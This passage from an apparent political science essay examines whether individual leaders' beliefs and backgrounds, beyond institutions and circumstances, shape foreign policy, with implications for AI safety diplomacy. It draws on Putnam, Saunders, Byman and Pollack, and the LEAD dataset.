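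Peter III fits the theory well. Empress Elizabeth made him her heir when he was 14 because he was Peter the Great's grandson, and no institution tested his judgment. Donald Trump, who had held no public office before 2017, is the obvious recent example, though the governing coalition also changed when he succeeded Biden in 2025.

Mikhail Gorbachev is the hard case for the filtering argument. He spent some thirty years rising through the Soviet Communist Party, which filtered its officials about as thoroughly as any organisation has. He then withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, agreed to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles and let the governments of Eastern Europe fall. The party had watched how he behaved while others could end his career, which is weak evidence of how a person will behave once nobody can. Defenders of filtering can answer that the Soviet economy was failing, and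 that any General Secretary chosen in 1985 would have had to retreat. Some retreat was perhaps unavoidable, but it is much less obvious that any of his colleagues would have gone so far or so fast.

### Elites close to the president

Filtering happens before a leader takes office. Elizabeth Saunders has studied the people who constrain American presidents afterwards. Her book *The Insiders' Game* (2024) argues that on questions of war and peace, these are mainly elites rather than voters. Presidential advisers, legislators and military officers know more than the public does, and they can alert the public if they disapprove. A president who wants to start or end a war has to bargain for their support. This explains how presidents can fight wars that voters dislike, and it means that opinion polls are a poor guide to how much freedom a president has to act.

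Bargaining with elites can loosen constraints on leaders as well as impose them. According to an old idea, only a hawk can make peace, as Richard Nixon did when he went to China, because nobody suspects a hawk of weakness. *The Ratification Premium*, an article on arms control that Saunders wrote with Sarah Kreps and Kenneth Schultz, accepts this logic but argues that dovish presidents are not "captives of their type", because they can win over sceptical elites with concessions. To get the New START treaty with Russia through the Senate in 2010, Barack Obama's administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

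Saunders's work partly supports both sides. Institutions determined that Obama had to make concessions and to whom, but a president who cared less about the treaty could have refused, and there would have been no treaty.

### A range of choice is not a choice

Putnam's article contains the best argument against treating domestic politics as decisive. He began by assuming that negotiators have no views of their own, then dropped the assumption as unrealistic and concluded that a leader in effect has a veto. His example is the Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany and created the League of Nations. By his account, perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate favoured ratification with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted but Woodrow Wilson would not. Wilson told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing", and urged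 Democrats to oppose the amended treaty. In March 1920 it fell seven votes short in the Senate.

The win-sets overlapped, but the leader prevented the deal. (Wilson was hardly a filtered candidate, since his only elected office before the presidency was two years as governor of New Jersey.) In this model, a leader who opposes an agreement can usually stop it, while one who wants it can succeed only if the groups at home will accept it or can be brought to accept it. If the model is right, the leader view should explain failed agreements better than successful ones.

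Leaders also choose among deals that would all pass. Putnam imagined a country where 45% of people prefer agreement A to no agreement and no agreement to B, another 45% prefer B to no agreement and no agreement to A, and the last 10% like B best, then A, then no agreement. Either agreement would win 55% of the vote against no agreement, so the negotiator decides the outcome by choosing which one to bring home. If instead 90% held the first ranking and 10% the last, only A could pass, and the negotiator could choose only between A and no agreement. Putnam used the example to show that a divided country may find it easier to make agreements abroad, but it also shows that division can give a leader more influence over the terms.

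A defender of institutions can accept this and still argue that we can predict a leader's choices within the range from the leader's coalition. In another of Putnam's examples, a trade deal that helped Silicon Valley and hurt the steel town of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, would have suited Ronald Reagan, who could add young Californian professionals to his supporters and had no hope of winning the steelworkers anyway. Walter Mondale, his Democratic opponent in 1984, might have found the same deal impossible. On this reading, the two men would have differed over the deal because they relied on different voters.

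But politicians also choose which groups to court, and another Republican might have tried harder for Aliquippa. A study that treats the coalition as given will therefore credit the groups with choices that the leader made years earlier, a problem Greenstein warned about for circumstances in general. Still, leaders can only recruit from the groups a country has, and changing coalitions later is difficult. Putnam described a politician as having a "fixed investment" in a particular set of supporters. Leaders probably have the most freedom while they are assembling a coalition and less once they depend on it. If so, the promises of a first campaign would be better evidence of what a leader personally wants than the compromises of a second term.

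## Leaders' beliefs as a cause of policy

Even a first campaign is imperfect evidence of what a leader believes, because candidates make promises to win votes. The leader view needs evidence that two people who could have held the same office, with the same rivals and supporters, would have acted differently because they believed different things. This can happen in the assurance game, where a leader restrains only if they think p, the chance that the rival will restrain, is higher than 2/3. But the game can't show how much real leaders' beliefs differ, or whether those beliefs came before the policies.

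### The case for studying individuals

Byman and Pollack answer three reasons that political scientists give for leaving individuals out. The first is that individuals matter little compared with anarchy, domestic politics and institutions. The second is that individuals matter occasionally but vary too much to generalise about. The third is a set of theoretical objections, including Waltz's point that human nature is constant and his early preference for theories with few variables.

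They argue against preferring simple theories. A model with hundreds of variables that took a month to run but predicted states' behaviour perfectly would, they say, be far more useful than a one-variable model that captures only occasional tendencies. That is true, but nobody has such a model. A theory with many variables can fit the past closely and still predict badly, so it makes sense to start with a few traits of leaders rather than whole biographies.

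Byman and Pollack answer the claim that individuals count for little with five historical cases, including Hitler, Napoleon and Ayatollah Khomeini. Most Germans in the 1930s wanted to undo the Treaty of Versailles, but few wanted another great war, and Britain and France would have conceded a lot to avoid one. Byman and Pollack conclude that only Hitler's ambitions made a general war unavoidable. He then attacked France and the Soviet Union against his generals' advice. Napoleon kept fighting after 1807, when he already dominated Europe and the French were tiring of war. His presence also made French armies stronger. The Duke of Wellington thought it was worth 40,000 men on a battlefield, at a time when 100,000 made a large army. Khomeini had recovered Iran's lost territory from Iraq by 1982, but he continued the war for six more years in the hope of removing Saddam Hussein.

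The other two cases compare leaders. Otto von Bismarck kept Germany allied with Russia and persuaded the other powers that it wanted no more territory in Europe. After Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890, Germany dropped the Russian alliance, though Russia offered concessions to keep it. The Kaiser's government later built a fleet that drove Britain towards Germany's enemies. Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Hafez al-Asad of Syria were both dictators from minority groups, and their countries had weak institutions and stronger neighbours. Both expected more pressure from the United States and Israel as Soviet power collapsed. Saddam invaded Kuwait, while Asad joined the American-led coalition against him.

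Byman and Pollack admit that they chose "easy" cases, where the individual's influence was obvious, and that some reckless leaders may have kept the peace and escaped notice. So the cases show that a leader can have an enormous effect, but not how often one does. Even the comparison of Saddam and Asad is imperfect, because their countries' situations differed. Iraq had just finished an eight-year war and owed billions of dollars to Kuwait, a rich and weakly defended neighbour, while Syria faced no similar temptation.

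### When individuals matter most

Byman and Pollack draw thirteen hypotheses from their cases to show that generalising about individuals is possible. For example, they expect risk-tolerant leaders to cause more wars and predictable leaders to have stronger alliances. Three of the hypotheses describe conditions that give individuals more influence.

Individuals should matter more where one person holds most of the power, as the Russian tsars did. They should also matter more when institutions and outside pressures conflict or do not clearly favour one policy. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British Foreign Office advised against sending a task force, defence officials doubted that Britain could retake the islands, and the Treasury feared the cost. Slightly more than half of the opinion polls taken before the fighting suggested that the public did not think the islands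 were worth British casualties. Margaret Thatcher went to war anyway, and Byman and Pollack think that another prime minister might well have negotiated. Individuals should also matter more in times of great change, because one person can act faster than a bureaucracy or a parliament.

Kaarbo adds that leaders' beliefs also matter more in decisions that involve trade-offs or symbolism. AI safety diplomacy meets several of these conditions, since the technology is changing quickly and most governments want both to lead in it and to limit its dangers. Leaders should therefore have a large effect on it, and finding only a small effect would be strong evidence against the leader view.

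The conditions are plausible but hard to test. Byman and Pollack say that an exceptionally charismatic leader can overcome strong institutions, so it is hard to find a case that would count against their hypothesis about concentrated power. Researchers can also easily call a period fluid just because somebody transformed it, which is the circular argument that Greenstein warned against.

Byman and Pollack restated their case in "Beyond Great Forces" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2019), using then-current rulers such as Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. A more recent essay by the political scientist Rose McDermott, "Trump, Putin, and the return of the 'great man' theory", goes further and argues that individuals can capture states. She cites Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and Donald Trump's attack on Venezuela. She adds that leaders who build power around themselves are prone to narcissism and paranoia,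 and recommends trying to understand how they think rather than relying on models of the international system. Like Byman and Pollack, she chose her examples after the events. A fairer test would measure leaders' beliefs first and then see what they do.

### Saunders on threats and interventions

Saunders came close to doing this in *Leaders at War* (2011). She asked why some American interventions try to rebuild another country's institutions while others only repel an attack or stop the fighting. She defines an intervention as an open, short-term deployment of at least 1,000 combat-ready ground troops. Her earlier *Transformative Choices* (2009) had set out the theory and the Vietnam case.

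Her answer depends on what a president thinks makes other states dangerous. An *internally focused* president thinks a country becomes a threat, or falls to an enemy, because of how it is governed. An *externally focused* president looks at a country's alliances and conduct abroad, and cares much less about its government. All Cold War presidents opposed communism, but Saunders counts Kennedy, Carter and Reagan as internally focused and Eisenhower, Johnson and Nixon as externally focused, so the distinction does not follow party lines or separate hawks from doves. She predicts that the first group will favour *transformative* interventions, which try to change institutions, and the second *nontransformative* ones. She does not predict that either group will intervene more often.

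Saunders treats the choice as a comparison of costs and benefits, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a president values a friendly foreign policy in the target country at 10. Rebuilding the country's institutions has a 50% chance of success and costs 4, while simply driving out the enemy has a 70% chance and costs 3. If better institutions are worth a further b to the president, the transformative strategy is worth

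0.5(10 + b) − 4,

and the nontransformative strategy is worth 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4. The president should choose transformation only if b is above 6. One who puts b at 10 will rebuild the country and one who puts it at 0 will not, even if both accept the same military estimates.

Beliefs also affect policy more slowly, through what Saunders calls policy investments. A president who expects bad government abroad to cause trouble trains troops and funds agencies to deal with it before any crisis begins. If this preparation raises the chance of a successful transformation from 50% to 60%, the value of b at which the president switches falls from 6 to about 3.3.

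Saunders measured presidents' beliefs using evidence from before they took office, because inferring the beliefs from their interventions would make the theory true by definition. She looked at how each man explained threats, whether he discussed poorer countries' institutions or only their allegiance, and what he thought foreign aid was for. She also studied only American presidents during the Cold War, which holds American institutions and the rivalry with the Soviet Union roughly constant.

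In Congress, Kennedy consistently emphasized the internal causes of conflicts abroad. In 1951 he toured the Middle East and Asia for seven weeks, and wrote in his journal that the communists in Vietnam were preaching independence, reform and development. He thought the United States would lose if it defended only the status quo. That year he also told an audience in Massachusetts that the crisis over British oil interests in Iran was "not over oil alone" and blamed corrupt and inefficient government. In 1954 he said the war in Indochina was internal, so guarantees against a Chinese invasion would be of little use.

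Johnson cared much more about where the communists were advancing than about why. In 1954 he sponsored a Senate resolution against outside interference in the Americas during a crisis in Guatemala, but wrote to a constituent that he did not "know the names and the characters of the rebels". The subcommittee on military preparedness that he chaired showed no discernible interest in guerrilla warfare, and he sometimes felt that the United States should abolish foreign aid.

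As president, Kennedy repeatedly refused to send conventional forces to South Vietnam, though several senior advisers recommended it. He sent military advisers instead, and in 1962 adopted a plan to move villagers into defended settlements where civilian teams would set up local government. The plan failed badly. In 1963 he was willing to consider a coup against President Diem, an ally, because he thought Diem's misrule was losing the war. Johnson, as vice president, opposed the coup. Two days after Kennedy's death, Johnson told his advisers that they had put too much effort into social reform and that he wanted to win the war. In 1965 he chose to bomb the North and send American troops to seek out and kill insurgents in the South.

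Eisenhower tolerated brutal and corrupt allies as long as they were anti-communist. The troops he sent to Lebanon in 1958 showed that the United States would keep its promises, and they did not try to change Lebanese institutions.

Logevall, MacDonald and colleagues (2012), in a roundtable on *Leaders at War*, admired the archival work but doubted that this one belief could explain so much. Paul MacDonald pointed out that seven more regiments of North Vietnamese regulars had moved south by the spring of 1965, so Johnson was fighting a different war from Kennedy's. He also suggested that Johnson's reluctance to reform Vietnam came less from his view of threats than from doubt that Americans could remake Asian societies. Eisenhower may have intervened in Lebanon but not in Iraq in 1958 simply because landing in Beirut was easier.

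The objection about timing is serious, but Saunders has a good answer to part of it. Johnson disliked Kennedy's approach while he was vice president, when both men were looking at the same war. Some officials were still recommending a political strategy in July 1965, so the North's escalation did not make Johnson's choice automatic. The evidence is much weaker on how many troops Kennedy would have sent, or whether he would have withdrawn. MacDonald's impression was that beliefs affect the form of an intervention more than whether it happens. If that also holds for diplomacy, leaders' beliefs should affect the terms of an agreement more than whether one is reached.

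### Measuring beliefs from speeches

Archives open slowly, so researchers studying recent leaders often use public speech. In *operational code analysis*, they try to infer a leader's general beliefs about politics from it. Nathan Leites developed the idea around 1950 to study the Soviet leadership, and Alexander George reduced it in 1969 to ten questions, such as whether political life is mainly harmony or conflict and how far a person can control events. Since the 1990s researchers have answered the questions by counting verbs. If a leader describes other people's actions with 70 cooperative verbs and 30 hostile ones, the score for the friendliness of the political world is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. In 2008 Jonathan Renshon applied the method to George W. Bush and found that Bush saw the world as more hostile after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

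Margaret Hermann's trait coding covers personality as well as belief. Her seven traits include distrust of others, the need for power and *conceptual complexity*, which means a readiness to see nuance. Coders measure complexity by comparing how often a leader uses words such as "possibly" with how often the leader uses words such as "certainly". Hermann preferred interviews and press conferences to prepared speeches, because a speech may reflect the traits of its speechwriter. In 2006 Stephen Dyson applied her scheme to Tony Blair's answers to questions in Parliament. Blair scored low on complexity and high on both the need for power and the belief that he could control events, which fits his determination to join the invasion of Iraq.

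Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), studied how leaders of France, Australia, Argentina and India thought of their own nations. He argued that the leaders most determined to get nuclear weapons were *oppositional nationalists*, who feared a particular foreign enemy and were confident that their nation could stand up to it. Few leaders have both traits, which would help explain why few of the states that could build the bomb have done so. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and did not test another for 24 years. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whom Hymans classes as an oppositional nationalist, became prime minister in March 1998 and ordered nuclear tests that May.

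Keren Yarhi-Milo asked in *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018) why some leaders will use force to look resolute and others will not. She drew on the psychological concept of *self-monitoring*, people's tendency to adjust their behaviour to manage how others see them. She asked historians to rate American presidents on this trait, and found that presidents rated as high self-monitors were more likely to use military force in international disputes. However, the historians knew what the presidents had done, which may have influenced their ratings.

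### Learning in office

Leaders who change a policy have not necessarily changed their beliefs. They may just have run out of alternatives. Saunders looked for signs that Kennedy or Johnson had revised their basic beliefs through experience or study, and found few. From late 1965 Johnson put more effort into protecting and winning over South Vietnamese villagers, but officials called this the "other war" and never fully integrated it with the military strategy. The change looks more like an adjustment to a failing policy than a new view of the problem. It is similarly unclear whether Trump and Britain's Andy Burnham, who both changed course on AI in 2026, had changed their beliefs.

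A great shock is perhaps the most likely cause of real learning. In the 2000 campaign Bush said that the mission in Somalia had gone wrong when it turned into nation-building, but by 2003 American officials were trying to rebuild the Iraqi state. Saunders, writing before the archives opened, did not settle whether September 11 had changed Bush's beliefs. The first plan for Iraq assumed that its ministries and police would keep working after Saddam had gone, as an externally focused president would expect. Renshon's result suggests that Bush came to see the world as more hostile, but it does not show that he blamed the hostility on how other countries are governed. Whatever Bush came to believe, his earlier choices limited him. Soon after taking office he had cancelled a directive meant to preserve the lessons of past peace operations, and the United States was badly prepared when it needed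 those lessons.

If an event would have persuaded anyone in office to change policy, the change is due to circumstances rather than to the leader. But leaders who start with different beliefs can respond differently even when they reason equally well. Suppose a rival makes a conciliatory gesture that a government planning restraint would make 80% of the time and one planning to race would make 40% of the time. A leader who initially put p, the probability that the rival plans restraint, at 0.6 should raise it to 0.75, and will restrain in the assurance game. A leader who began at 0.3 should raise it only to 0.46, and will race. A leader who thinks the gesture is a trick that any rival would try will not raise p at all.

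Advisers can also change a leader's mind, though leaders usually choose their advisers. Kennedy recruited academic experts on development who largely confirmed what he already thought. Advisers have more influence over a leader without settled views. Janice Gross Stein argued in 1994 that Mikhail Gorbachev lacked settled views on security policy and learned from reform-minded experts and by trial and error. Many heads of government were probably in a similar position on AI in 2023, since few had said much about advanced systems before taking office. Researchers who use Saunders's method therefore have little to measure.

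Meeting a counterpart can change p a great deal without making it more accurate. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983. In Moscow in 1988, during his fourth summit with Gorbachev, he said that he had been talking about another era. Gorbachev's policies had changed by then too, so the meetings were not the only possible cause. Neville Chamberlain came back from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word, and six months later German troops occupied Prague. Yarhi-Milo's earlier book, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), found that leaders judging a rival's intentions relied heavily on personal impressions, while their intelligence agencies paid more attention to military capabilities.

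### Excuses and selection

Leaders often give principled reasons for doing what suits them, so their stated beliefs may be excuses rather than causes. Measuring beliefs before a leader takes office largely answers this objection, because nothing Kennedy said in 1951 can have been an excuse for a programme he adopted in 1962. His early statements could still have served his ambitions as a congressman, and Saunders accepts that he wanted to build a reputation in foreign policy. But his 1951 tour met with more indifference and hostility at home than praise, and some of the clearest evidence of his beliefs comes from his travel journal rather than his public statements.

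Measuring leaders' beliefs before they act does not answer the objection that parties and voters choose leaders for those beliefs. Vajpayee's nationalism, for example, was decades old when he ordered India's nuclear tests, so he did not adopt it to justify them. But his party's 1998 election manifesto had promised to exercise India's option to introduce nuclear weapons. If the party would only have chosen a leader who agreed with that promise, another prime minister from the party would probably have ordered the tests too, and Vajpayee's own effect would be close to zero.

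The comparison of Kennedy and Johnson is less open to this objection than most. Johnson became president because Kennedy was assassinated, and Kennedy had picked him as his running mate largely to win votes in the South, so Johnson's views on Vietnam had little to do with his promotion. He won the November 1964 election before the main escalation, but he ran as the more cautious candidate, against Barry Goldwater. Few leaders come to power so nearly by accident. After an ordinary election or party contest, a new leader's earlier beliefs may predict the new policy very well, but a researcher may still not know whether the leader caused the policy or was chosen by people who already wanted it.

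## Leaders' backgrounds as a predictor of policy

Saunders needed archives to establish what a few presidents believed, and nobody could repeat that work for every head of government since the nineteenth century. Biographical facts are much easier to collect for thousands of leaders, because reference books usually record whether a leader served in the army, joined a rebellion or went to university. These facts also date from before the leader took office, so unlike a stated belief, they can't be an excuse for a policy. Researchers hope they can stand in for beliefs and temperament that nobody recorded, but they are imperfect substitutes. For example, Kaiser Wilhelm II and Jimmy Carter both served in the armed forces without seeing combat, yet their foreign policies were very different.

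### What the datasets record

Most of this research starts from Archigos, a dataset that Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza introduced in 2009. It identifies the person who actually held power in each of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and a later version continues to 2015. It records the dates on which leaders entered and left office, whether they did so by the usual rules, by force or through a foreign power, and what happened to them afterwards. The exact dates help researchers avoid blaming a war that began in March on a leader who took over in June, an easy mistake with yearly data.

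Cali Ellis, Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam built on Archigos to create LEAD (Leader Experience and Attribute Descriptions), which adds information about leaders' earlier lives. In *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a review of their book, Serwer (2016) says LEAD covers more than 2,400 leaders between 1875 and 2004. The variables include military service, combat, rebellion, education, occupation, childhood poverty and birth order. Serwer found the evidence persuasive but objected to the separate data on wars, in which Franjo Tudjman of Croatia is held responsible for starting the Bosnian war and Slobodan Milošević of Serbia escapes most of the blame. An error like that links a war to the wrong leader's background, even if the coders researched both men carefully.

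### Soldiers and rebels

*How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2014) predicted that the most aggressive leaders would include those who had served in the military without seeing combat, because they are familiar with armed force but have never faced death in battle. It predicted the same of former rebels, because joining a rebellion is a gamble that usually fails, and the rebels who end up in power have seen it succeed.

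They recorded whether each leader started a militarized dispute in each year in office. In such a dispute one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and most stop far short of war. In the raw data, leaders who had never served started a dispute in about 14% of their years. The figure was about 24% for those who had served without combat, and 22% for both combat veterans and former rebels. Horowitz and Stam then fitted a model to 10,683 leader-years, adjusting for the state's power, its form of government, recent challenges from other states, the leader's age and several other things. It gave these estimates:

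| Leader's background | Chance of starting a dispute in a given year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| No rebel past | 11% |
| Rebel past | 17% |
| Rebel past and military service without combat | 24% |

They report the increases as 55% for leaders who had served without seeing combat and 58% for former rebels, or about six extra disputes per hundred years of rule in each case. The adjustments reduced the gap between combat veterans and leaders who had never served from about eight percentage points to one. So the gap in the raw data came more from the states the veterans led than from their time in combat.

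The result for service without combat depends heavily on the type of government. In a version of the model that separates severe autocracies from other states, this background adds about 15 percentage points to the yearly chance of a dispute in the autocracies. Elsewhere it adds about one point, too little to distinguish from zero. Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?*, attribute such differences to the weaker constraints on autocrats. Parties in democracies may also filter out the most belligerent officers before they get near the top. Whatever the explanation, service without combat is a very weak predictor of how a British or American leader will behave.

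Military service without combat roughly doubled the odds that a leader would start a full-scale war. Having been a rebel made no clear difference on its own, although leaders who had won as rebels started more wars.

### From 3% to 6%

*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, combines many facts about a leader's background into a single score for willingness to risk war. The score runs from 0 for the most risk-averse leaders to 100 for the most risk-tolerant, according to Virginia Magazine's *Fight or Flight*. The book profiles leaders including Mao Zedong, under whom China fought in Korea and against India, and Ayatollah Khomeini, who had risked defying the Shah before he took power. Stam told the University of Virginia news service that leaders' characteristics had a major effect even after the team controlled for the balance of power, democracy and geography.

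According to Serwer, older leaders were more willing to take risks, especially in democracies, while poverty, birth order and level of education mattered less. There were too few women to estimate the effect of gender. He also mentions José Figueres Ferrer of Costa Rica, whose background counted as risky and who took the unusual risk of abolishing his country's army. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge President Carter as another exception and claim only to show what is more likely on average. A later revision of the scores for American presidents produced results that differed from historians' assessments.

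Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders’ Willingness to Use Force*, offered a different measure that combines background with psychological traits and political orientation. They treated hawkishness as not directly observable and estimated it from the pattern of a leader's known characteristics, much as an examiner estimates ability from right and wrong answers. To fix the direction of the scale, they started Hitler at +1, the Dalai Lama at −1 and everyone else at 0.

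In *Leaders and War*, a chapter of his online book, Miles Williams estimates that a country's yearly chance of starting an international conflict rises from about 3% under the most dovish leader to 6% under the most hawkish. He ran his own regression on Carter and Smith's scores for 1875 to 2004, controlling for land and sea borders, major-power status and the time since the country last started a conflict. The percentages assume average values for all of these controls. Williams calls the estimate a bit noisy and says that it doesn't prove that leaders matter.

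The yearly chance of starting a conflict doubles, but only to 6%, even under the most hawkish leader. The gap widens over a long term in office. If the years were independent, the chance of starting at least one conflict in eight years would be 22% under the most dovish leader and 39% under the most hawkish. However, countries rarely face a choice between these two extremes. Bill Clinton has the lowest score, −0.74, and Georgios Kondylis, a Greek general who seized power in 1935, has the highest, almost 2. Many leaders are near −0.5. If the model's curve runs smoothly between its end points, moving from −0.5 to +0.5 raises the yearly chance only from about 3.2% to 4.1%.

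The scores also do little to predict particular decisions. Neville Chamberlain scored nearly −0.5 but declared war on Germany, and Clinton bombed Serbia in 1999. The United States was a major power with forces and allies across the world, so even a dovish president had many occasions to use force.

Carter and Smith also used the record of conflict to build their measure. When it wasn't obvious whether a background should make a leader more hawkish, they checked whether leaders who had it started more disputes or fewer, and coded it accordingly. Twenty facts about leaders that had nothing to do with conflict would still, by chance, go with slightly more or slightly less of it in the data. If a researcher reversed the coding of those that went with less, a score that added up all twenty would seem to predict the conflicts. The bias may be small with so many leaders, but the effect is small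 too. A fairer test would check whether the scores predicted the actions of leaders who took office after 2004.

### Nuclear weapons, schooling and careers

The research closest to technology policy is about nuclear weapons. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2015) argues that leaders who were once rebels are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. An excerpt from *Why Leaders Fight* (Stam, Ellis and Horowitz) gives a reason: former rebels know how easily a government can fall and a country can lose its independence. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's own summary, *The Unexpected Factor That Predicts Nuclear Proliferation* (2015), calls the link unexpected. The link is plausible, but the base rate is low because few governments have ever tried to build the bomb. If one leader in a hundred tried, and former rebels were three times as likely to try,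 97 of every 100 former rebels would still not do so.

A nuclear programme needs scientists, money and years of support from other officials as well as the leader's backing, so a state's behaviour is a poor guide to what its leader wanted. *The Study of Leaders in Nuclear Proliferation and How to Reinvigorate It* recommends that researchers try to explain the leader's attitude instead. This approach would also help in studying agreements, because a leader may want one and fail to get it. Other governments may respond to a leader's past. Former rebels who develop nuclear capacity are more often the targets of military disputes than other leaders who do so.

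Research on leaders' education and careers has mostly concerned domestic policy. In 2009 Axel Dreher and colleagues studied more than 500 leaders and found that market reforms were more likely under former entrepreneurs and former scientists. Thomas Gift and Daniel Krcmaric reported in 2017 that countries were more likely to become democratic under leaders who had studied in the West. Mark Nieman and Maxwell Allamong's *Schools of Thought* (2023) examines how leaders' education relates to policy. Counting only years of study, as many datasets do, treats an engineer trained in Moscow the same as a lawyer trained at Harvard.

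Leaders' backgrounds probably matter more at some times than at others. In *When Do Leader Backgrounds Matter?* (2024), Michael Goldfien, Michael Joseph and Krcmaric studied this using the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for American presidents. The source suits the question because a new president has to rely on earlier experience, while one who has read briefings for six years also has that information. If briefings displace experience, leaders' backgrounds should predict their first decisions better than their later ones.

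### Do dangerous times choose soldiers?

A country that expects conflict may prefer a soldier as its leader. If conflict then comes, the data will link soldiers with conflict even if a civilian would have acted the same way. A leader's background therefore partly reflects the circumstances c, not only the difference between leaders a and b.

This can produce a large error. Let γ be the amount that danger adds to the yearly chance of a dispute, and let δ be the difference between soldiers and other leaders in the share of their years in office that are dangerous. If background has no effect at all, soldiers will still appear more aggressive by

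γ × δ.

If danger adds 20 percentage points to the chance of conflict, and 60% of ex-soldiers' years in office are dangerous against 30% of other leaders', military service will appear to add 6 points (0.2 × 0.3) even if it has no effect. That is as large as the effect Horowitz and Stam estimated for service without combat. Controls remove this error only as far as they measure the danger. If they captured half of the difference, 3 points would remain.

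Countries that fear conflict may choose leaders with military experience, so Horowitz and Stam tested whether this could explain their results. They controlled for whether another state had challenged the country in the previous five years. They also checked how long leaders had been in office when disputes began, since countries that chose such leaders just before a dispute would show unusually short tenures, and found no such pattern. Their strongest argument is that a country that fears conflict should prefer leaders who have actually fought, which would make combat veterans look aggressive. After the adjustments, however, leaders who had served without seeing combat stood out as more aggressive.

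This answer works well for countries that choose their leaders deliberately. It is less convincing for severe autocracies, where nearly all of the effect of military service without combat appears. Officers there often take power by force, and the disorder that lets them do so may also cause disputes with neighbours. Horowitz and Stam's result for former rebels held when they controlled for recent civil war, revolutionary government and irregular entry into office, but they did not report the same check for military service without combat.

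Researchers often add *country fixed effects*, which give each country its own baseline and so compare its leaders only with one another. This removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as a long border with a hostile neighbour. Williams's regression has no country fixed effects, so some of the gap he finds between 3% and 6% may come from differences between countries that tend to produce hawks and countries that don't. *Year fixed effects* remove the influence of shocks that affect every country at once, such as a world war.

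Neither can account for a danger that rises in one country and brings a soldier to power there. Country fixed effects also discard information, because a country whose leaders all had the same background contributes nothing to the comparison. Giving each leader a separate baseline wouldn't solve the problem, because leaders' pasts don't change while they are in office, so the baseline would absorb the effect of their backgrounds.

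Adding controls can hide part of a leader's effect. A leader who has governed for ten years may have provoked the challenges of the last five, and controlling for those challenges then removes that influence from the estimate. Greenstein's warning about leaders who reshape their circumstances applies here. Partly for these reasons, Horowitz and Stam also tested their argument on leaders who took office almost at random, such as after a predecessor's unexpected death.

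Rebellion may make people bold, or bold people may be more likely to rebel. The distinction matters less for estimating the leader effect, because either way Fidel Castro would differ from another plausible leader of Cuba, and the effect includes all of that difference. It would matter to anyone who hoped to produce calmer leaders by changing the experiences of young officers.

### From war to agreements

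These results may not carry over to cooperation at all. A government can start a dispute alone, but it needs a partner to make an agreement. The same appetite for risk can also work in the opposite direction. In the assurance game, restraint is the gamble, because it pays either 4 or 0, while racing pays 3 or 2. Suppose a risk-taking leader values each payoff at its square. Restraint is then better when

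16p > 9p + 4(1 − p),

that is, when p is above 0.36, compared with 0.67 for a leader who is neutral about risk. A cautious leader who values each payoff at its square root needs p to be above 0.84. If the indices measure appetite for risk, the leaders they rate as most dangerous should be the readiest to restrain. If they measure hostility or distrust instead, those leaders will put p lower and race. The biographical data can't tell these apart.

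A leader's background can predict only some of his policies, as the careers of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat show. Begin had led an armed revolt against British rule in Palestine, and Sadat had joined the officers who overthrew Egypt's king. Sadat attacked Israel in 1973 and Begin invaded Lebanon in 1982, but between those wars they made the first peace treaty between Israel and an Arab state. The evidence on age is also mixed. Older heads of government seem readier to risk war, but research on rebel commanders suggests that older ones are better at compromise.

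No published study appears to link leaders' backgrounds to international agreements on technology, including AI. Such a study would be hard to do, since these agreements are few and the LEAD dataset stops in 2004. Anecdotes are a poor substitute because they can support opposite conclusions. Margaret Thatcher, who trained as a chemist, hosted a conference in London on saving the ozone layer in 1989. But two years earlier, in the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, her government had resisted the deep cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals that the United States wanted. Ronald Reagan, a former actor, had approved the American position.

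## Can a leader's effect be measured?

Nobody can find out what another prime minister or president would have done about the ozone layer, because Thatcher and Reagan were in office. Jervis (2013) raised the general problem in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* and was somewhat sceptical of the new research on leaders.

The American election of 1952 shows why a leader's effect is so hard to measure. Dwight Eisenhower promised to go to Korea, where the United States had been fighting since 1950, and he won easily. Six months after he took office, the two sides signed an armistice. But leaders are not chosen at random. Many Americans voted for Eisenhower because they were tired of the war, and they would have pressed his opponent, Adlai Stevenson, to end it too. Stalin, who had wanted the war to continue, died in March 1953, within weeks of Eisenhower's inauguration, so the effects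 of the two changes are hard to separate. And since only Eisenhower faced those circumstances, there is no record of what Stevenson would have done.

Campaign speeches are a poor substitute for that record because they can make a leader's effect look much larger than it is. Candidates often differ less in office than they do in campaigns. The Republican platform of 1952 condemned the containment of communism as negative, futile and immoral, but Eisenhower kept the policy as president and did not intervene when Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. In 1992 Bill Clinton attacked George H. W. Bush for being too soft on China, but two years later he dropped his own attempt to tie trade with China to human rights.

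Leaders also have more freedom to choose in some situations than in others. Dyson, borrowing a phrase from Jervis, says that when the "room is on fire", everybody runs for the door, whatever their personality. Routine decisions also leave leaders little freedom. For the many situations in between, Dyson recommends disciplined guesses about what another leader would have done, such as how Richard Nixon would have handled the Cuban Missile Crisis if he had won the close election of 1960.

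### Would Al Gore have invaded Iraq?

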